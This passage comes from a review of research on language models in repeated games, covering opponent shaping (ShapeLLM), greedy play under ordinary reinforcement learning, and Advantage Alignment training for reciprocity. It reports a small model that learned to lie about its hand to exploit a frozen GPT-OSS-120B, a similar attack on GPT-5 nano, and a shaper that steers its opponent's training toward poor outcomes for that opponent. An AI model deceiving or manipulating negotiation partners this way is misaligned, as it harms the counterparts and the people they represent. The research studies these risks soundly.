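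⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 4 ≈ 3.67.

The shaper's opponent could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting but ended up with 0.10. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply at first, held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. A likely reason the opponent didn't return to defecting is that it had almost stopped by then, so training had little defection to reinforce.

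The result in matching pennies also depends on the opponent's weakness. The opponent could have guaranteed itself an average of zero by playing randomly, but it lost almost every round, so it must have become very predictable. In chicken, each pair of naive learners settled into a pattern where one player swerved and got 1 while the other drove straight and got 3. Which player swerved varied across these pairs, but when one player was a shaper, its opponent always swerved.

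The last two games show that a shaper can also help its opponent. In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs ended up hunting hares for 1 point each, although hunting the stag together would have given them 4 points each. Every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6 and left its opponent's payoffs unchanged. Both players ended up cooperating in every run, even though the opponent could still gain in any single round by defecting.

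The shaper cooperated there because the researchers had made cooperation its best outcome. They also considered rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this works less well. The shaper would then do best by cooperating whatever the opponent did, so the opponent could safely defect. A shaper can teach its opponent to cooperate only if it has some reason to withhold its own cooperation.

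Garcia Segura and colleagues checked the shaper's results under several conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against opponents that began with roughly a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of cooperating. When the prompt showed the payoffs in a table, it earned less, 3.50 to its opponent's 0.53. When the researchers reversed the order of the actions, it earned 3.99, but they had to add a bonus for exploration because both players began by cooperating almost every time.

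The researchers also gave one naive learner a count of outcomes within the current episode, to see whether extra information alone would explain the results. It didn't help in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player earned 2.60 and the other 1.38, which looked like shaping. But when they changed the letters that labeled the other player's actions, the better-informed player earned 1.00 and the other 3.00. The choice of letters had determined which player was more inclined to swerve at the start, and training then settled on the outcome in which that player swerved.

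This control does not fully rule out the possibility that the shaper gained by learning more slowly than its opponent. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's, and a slow learner can sometimes gain from a faster one that adapts to it. Both players in the control used the naive learner's training settings. A further test would give a naive learner the shaper's settings but not its longer view.

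The researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent and then tested it with that opponent. The results show that one language model can steer another while they train together, but not that a trained shaper can steer a new opponent. All the opponents were also versions of the same small model and used the same learning algorithm, which made them about as predictable as possible.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

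The naive pairs in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection, but they were very small models choosing single letters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether larger models that can write messages also learn to defect. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, by having each play against itself. Each player used ordinary reinforcement learning to raise its own reward.

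They used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with its actions labelled A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and they valued the items differently. The third was a new game called Trust-and-Split, in which each round goes as follows.

1. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. For the player whose hand wins, each of ten coins is worth 10 points. For the other, each coin is worth 1.
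2. Each player sends one message. It may say anything, including a lie.
3. Both players say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to what they asked for.
4. Both players see the hands and the requests before the next round.

If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. The player with the winning hand then earns 50 points and the other earns 5, an average of 27.5. If they are honest about their hands and give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, that player earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Over many rounds each player averages 50, but only if the one with the losing hand can trust the other to give up the coins when their positions are reversed.

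With ordinary training, every model family learned to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models were more cooperative before this training. In Trust-and-Split, they were honest about their hands but still asked for all the coins. The social habits that language models learn from text therefore did not prevent the greedy play long known from small networks.

The researchers also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. In one tactic, it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. Its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its partner was lying. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano, but that result comes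 from a single run.

Both victims were set to low reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't show that the same trick would work against them with more reasoning. It also isn't opponent shaping in the strict sense, because the victims did not learn. The small model found a good response to a fixed opponent with a weakness. This is a more immediate concern for companies that let models negotiate, because an attacker with enough access to such a model can practise against it.

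### Training models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping its partner when the agent's own recent rounds have gone well. They made two changes to get the method to work with language models.

The first was a group-relative baseline. To know whether an action was good, the algorithm needs an estimate of how the agent would normally have done from there. A separate network usually provides this estimate, but such networks tend to be unreliable with language models. Sampling many continuations from every point in a conversation would be too expensive. The researchers instead played each game several times with the same random events, such as the hands in Trust-and-Split, and calculated

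advantage = (points from this round on) − (average of the same figure in the other games of the group).

An agent that happens to get winning hands in eight rounds out of ten will score well even if it plays badly. Comparing its score with scores from other games that had the same hands removes that luck, and the remaining difference depends mostly on what the players did.

The second change was a buffer of past opponents. In each game, the agent had a 50% chance of facing an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. This keeps it from learning a strategy that works only against its current version, a problem that can make players cycle through strategies in matching pennies. Storing the earlier versions took little space because training changed only a small set of added parameters.

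Removing one component of the method at a time showed that different games required different components. The figures are average payoffs per round over three training runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Splitting items without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

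Without the Advantage Alignment term, all the agents became greedy. The buffer made a large difference only when the players split items without talking. The group baseline made a large difference only in Trust-and-Split, where luck and free conversation made the results noisier.

The next table shows the trained agents' results against different partners in Trust-and-Split, averaged over eight runs. The "greedy" agents had ordinary training, while the "generous" agents were trained to raise the sum of both players' points.

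| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous and generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The generous agents did best among themselves but badly against greedy ones. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment lost only a little to a greedy partner. That partner earned 30.0 points but could have earned 37.1 by being generous, so it had a reason to cooperate. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to cooperate. In the silent splitting game, pairs of Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 points, 86% of the maximum they could have earned together, while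 greedy pairs averaged 82.5.

The trained agents earned more than generous partners did in both splitting games, which suggests that they took some advantage of partners who never retaliated. One would expect this from a method that maximises the agent's own reward.

The averages also include failed runs, since two of the eight runs in each of the two splitting games ended in greedy play. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the best possible. A developer can discard a failed run after testing it, so these failures are manageable if training takes little compute. One Trust-and-Split run took about 48 hours on a single high-end chip. Transfer to other models is a bigger worry. When the researchers used the same settings on Olmo3 7B without tuning them for that model, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's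 output became malformed.

Even with Qwen, the researchers chose a different strength for the shaping term in each game. The agents became greedy if the term was too weak. If it was too strong, an agent could increase the term by doing badly itself, because the term multiplies the two players' advantages and the result is positive when both are negative.

When the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, the easiest game, but did not reach robust cooperation in the splitting games. Success in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a negotiation, including for the newer models that reciprocate reliably in that game.

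### Larger models, more players and unknown payoffs

Nobody seems to have repeated either training experiment independently or with much larger models. The work on Advantage Alignment shares several authors with the paper that introduced the method, and the original method failed Lee and colleagues' reproduction tests. Larger models could be harder to shape because they are better at noticing a pattern in their partner's behaviour, or easier to shape because they respond more quickly to incentives.

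A deployed language model usually keeps the same parameters while it is in use, so a partner in a negotiation can influence only what the model does in that conversation. ShapeLLM's influence works through the opponent's training, so it becomes possible if the developer later trains the model on those conversations. The developer could then filter the data or mix in other partners, which the naive learner in the experiment could not do.

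Both experiments also used games whose designers knew every payoff. Advantage Alignment needs these payoffs during training, but they are seldom known in real negotiations. A company could instead train copies of its own model against each other in artificial games and hope that reciprocity carries over to real ones. The models that applied lessons from short prisoner's dilemmas to a longer game suggest that it may not, although they learned from text in their prompts rather than through training.

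In a two-player game, an agent can direct its reward or punishment at its only partner. In a larger group, withholding cooperation from one player may hurt all the others, and an agent that often changes partners may never again meet the one it punished. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to support cooperation between language models. Contracts and mediators worked best with capable models. In a contract, players agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. With a mediator, players can let a third party make their decisions. Both methods change the game, so they rely less on predicting how the other models will learn, but someone has to be able to enforce the contract or run the mediator.
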